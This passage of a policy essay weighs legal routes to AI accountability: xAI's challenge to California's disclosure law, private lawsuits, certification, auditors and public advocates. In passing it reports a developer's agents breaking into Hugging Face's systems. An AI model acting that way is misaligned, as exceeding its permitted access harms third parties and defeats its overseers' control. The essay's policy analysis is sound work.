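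The latest ruling is from 4 March 2026, when Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a preliminary injunction requires that a win be likely. The duty to publish remains in force while xAI appeals. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

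California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, wants the court to apply the *Zauderer* test. Its brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though the campaigners it quotes think xAI will probably lose.

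The same appeals court gave a strong hint on 9 November in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate disclosure laws. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but held that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers or publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to making companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, and give value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary and the judges were divided, so WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) predicts further review.

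By this reasoning, a state can probably make an AI developer publish its test results and a log of its agents' break-ins, which are facts about its own operations. Requiring a forecast of what criminals will do with the model is legally riskier, and requiring an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is riskier still. Outsiders would most like to see the forecast. A state could argue that a company's forecast about its own product resembles a safety warning more than an opinion on climate policy, but it would be unwise to rely on this argument.

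The duty to answer objections is therefore the weakest part of the illustrative clause. It would be safer for the developer to give its evidence to an agency, which would write the assessment and answer critics in its own name. Outsiders would then sue the agency, and those with a concrete interest could rely on the relaxed standing test for procedural rights. The legislature could also regulate companies' conduct directly. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California could limit emissions this way, and a law requiring a 72-hour test similarly governs conduct more than speech.

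Evidence that disclosure works would also help. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. AI disclosure laws are too new to have produced comparable evidence.

### Abusive lawsuits and idle enforcers

Opponents of private enforcement fear that lawyers would bring cases for profit. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute by Goldberg and Hansen, who both work at a law firm that defends companies, argues that lawyers who can profit from enforcing regulations search for technical violations, recruit a few plaintiffs and threaten penalties so large that companies settle.

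Goldberg and Hansen's main example is Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people claim $1,000 or more per violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show actual harm. There were nine cases in the year before the ruling and 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints without proper disclosures. They also cite a law against unwanted calls and texts, under which plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67% more than the year before.

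They would let only government lawyers enforce AI rules, because officials investigate first and can let an honest company correct its mistake. California's attorney general reported that 75% of companies that received a notice to correct a violation of the state's privacy law came into compliance. They think private suits would burden American developers and push customers towards cheaper and less safe foreign systems.

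The Illinois figures are a good argument against penalties that multiply with every violation, but the illustrative clause has no penalties. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, and in 2024 Illinois limited each plaintiff to one recovery. Careful drafting can evidently help limit abuse. Goldberg and Hansen themselves credit a 1995 reform, which required securities plaintiffs to identify the false statement and prove a loss, with largely ending abuse in that field.

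Their disability law example is harder to dismiss. Under federal law, private plaintiffs in such cases can win only a court order and their legal fees, yet the plaintiff in *Acheson Hotels* filed more than 600 lawsuits in five years, so fees alone can sustain a litigation business. But she could choose among thousands of hotels, many of which could not afford to defend themselves, whereas few companies release frontier models and all of them can pay for lawyers. Limiting petitions to objections raised in the comment period would further reduce the opportunities for such lawsuits.

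Relying on officials is also risky because they may do nothing. Branch's testimony to Congress for Public Citizen, *From Principles to Policy* (2025), put political spending by large technology and electronics companies at more than $764.5 million in 2024 and 2025. Public Citizen is not a neutral source, since it is now suing five developers. The spending also does not prove that the industry controls officials, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium the industry wanted on state AI laws. But an official who depends on donations, or on a developer's products, has a reason not to act.

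A duty without a right to enforce it can also mean little in practice. Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 documents on AI policy from 19 American states. North Carolina's framework tells agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but denies those people any enforceable right to be notified. At the federal level, a 2024 memorandum required notice and a chance to opt out of some government AI systems, but its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements. Legislators could repeal a statutory right to sue, but officials could not remove it with a memorandum.

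### Judges, rivals and candour

Another objection is that judges cannot assess the safety of a model that its own developers do not fully understand. Two D.C. Circuit judges debated a similar problem in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol. David Bazelon warned that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was unreliable, and wanted courts to concentrate on whether the agency had followed an open procedure. Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough science to check the agency's reasoning. The illustrative clause mostly follows Bazelon, so a developer could give a polished answer that is technically wrong, and a judge without an expert might not notice.

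Delay could also help foreign companies and developers of open-weight models, whom an American court may be unable to reach. How much it helps them depends on the length of the pause. If the nearest foreign rival were six months behind, a 30-day delay would cut the lead in public releases to five months. Delaying every new model by 30 days would not shrink the lead further, as long as development continued during each delay. The objection is much stronger against an open-ended freeze, such as the one the four nonprofits want in San Francisco. It is also serious for any American developer whose customers would switch permanently during a 30-day delay.

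Competitors have misused public procedures. Anyone can petition the Food and Drug Administration about a drug, and makers of brand-name drugs have used this right to raise last-minute doubts about cheaper copies. The law professor Michael Carrier and his co-author Carl Minniti found that the agency rejected 92% of such petitions that it decided between 2011 and 2015. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), the California Supreme Court let a group of plastic bag makers and distributors challenge a ban on their product for lacking an environmental review. Excluding commercial losses as grounds for suing would deter only competitors who sue openly. The duty to disclose funding matters because it would expose competitors who fund other plaintiffs.

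Developers might also write less candid reports if every admission could become evidence against them. The illustrative clause punishes omissions, which gives developers some reason to include bad news, but it could not stop lawyers from telling engineers to leave their doubts out of internal emails. Congress faced a similar problem with aviation, and barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits. An AI law could protect honest assessments in the same way, but people whom the model later harms would lose useful evidence.

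### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. Ball expects competition between certifiers to produce better methods than a central regulator would, and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

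Ball also criticises laws that regulate individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold that captures only the frontier today will soon cover much smaller companies. This is a fair criticism of the illustrative clause, which applies to "covered models" and would need the exemption for minor updates discussed earlier. Ball prefers to regulate the company as a whole, which would also cover models it uses only internally.

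Certification would probably be faster than litigation and would leave the technical questions to specialists. But outsiders could not challenge a carelessly issued certificate, and some victims would lose a legal claim in exchange for supervision they cannot influence. The protection covers misuse by customers, so it should not affect a claim like Hugging Face's, where a developer's own agents did the damage. A legislature that adopted Ball's plan could add some accountability, without exposing every release to a lawsuit, by letting outsiders petition the government to review a certifier.

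### Substitutes that need no private lawsuit

Most states already fund an advocate who represents customers when electricity companies want to raise prices. A public advocate for AI could have permanent technical staff, security clearance and access to tests that a nonprofit would never see. California makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to the regulator's decisions. A legislature could support independent critics of AI in the same way, without giving them a right to sue.

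A right to trigger agency review would be simpler. If an accredited group, or a set number of affected organisations, submitted specific evidence, the agency would have to examine the model and publish an answer within, say, ten days, whereas a complaint under the EU's AI Act can go unanswered. The agency could still give a poor answer, and outsiders could do nothing about it without some access to a court.

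Some developers support outside auditors. In a 15 October 2026 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic proposed that auditors work inside the leading companies. Developers would pay for them through a state-run fund, which would make the auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model's release, its internal use or further work on it. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported in-house auditors but not the court orders.

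| Option | What an outsider can do | Who can delay a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocate | Bring evidence to a specialist lawyer | A court or agency, at the advocate's request | Politicians control the budget and the appointment |
| Right to trigger review | Force the agency to answer | The agency, if the law gives it that power | The answer may be poor |
| Outside auditors | Very little | A court, at the attorney general's request | The attorney general may not act |
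| Right to sue | Petition a court directly | The court | Cost, abuse and judges' limited expertise |

Anthropic's proposal would cover dangers inside the company that a public review would miss, and the evidence would come from people who had seen the systems. But an outsider would still depend on one elected official.

A legislature could combine the public advocate with the right to sue. American employment law already does something similar by normally requiring workers who allege discrimination to complain to a federal agency before they can sue. An AI statute could require outsiders to send their petition to the advocate on day 43, and let them file it themselves if the advocate had not taken the case by day 45.
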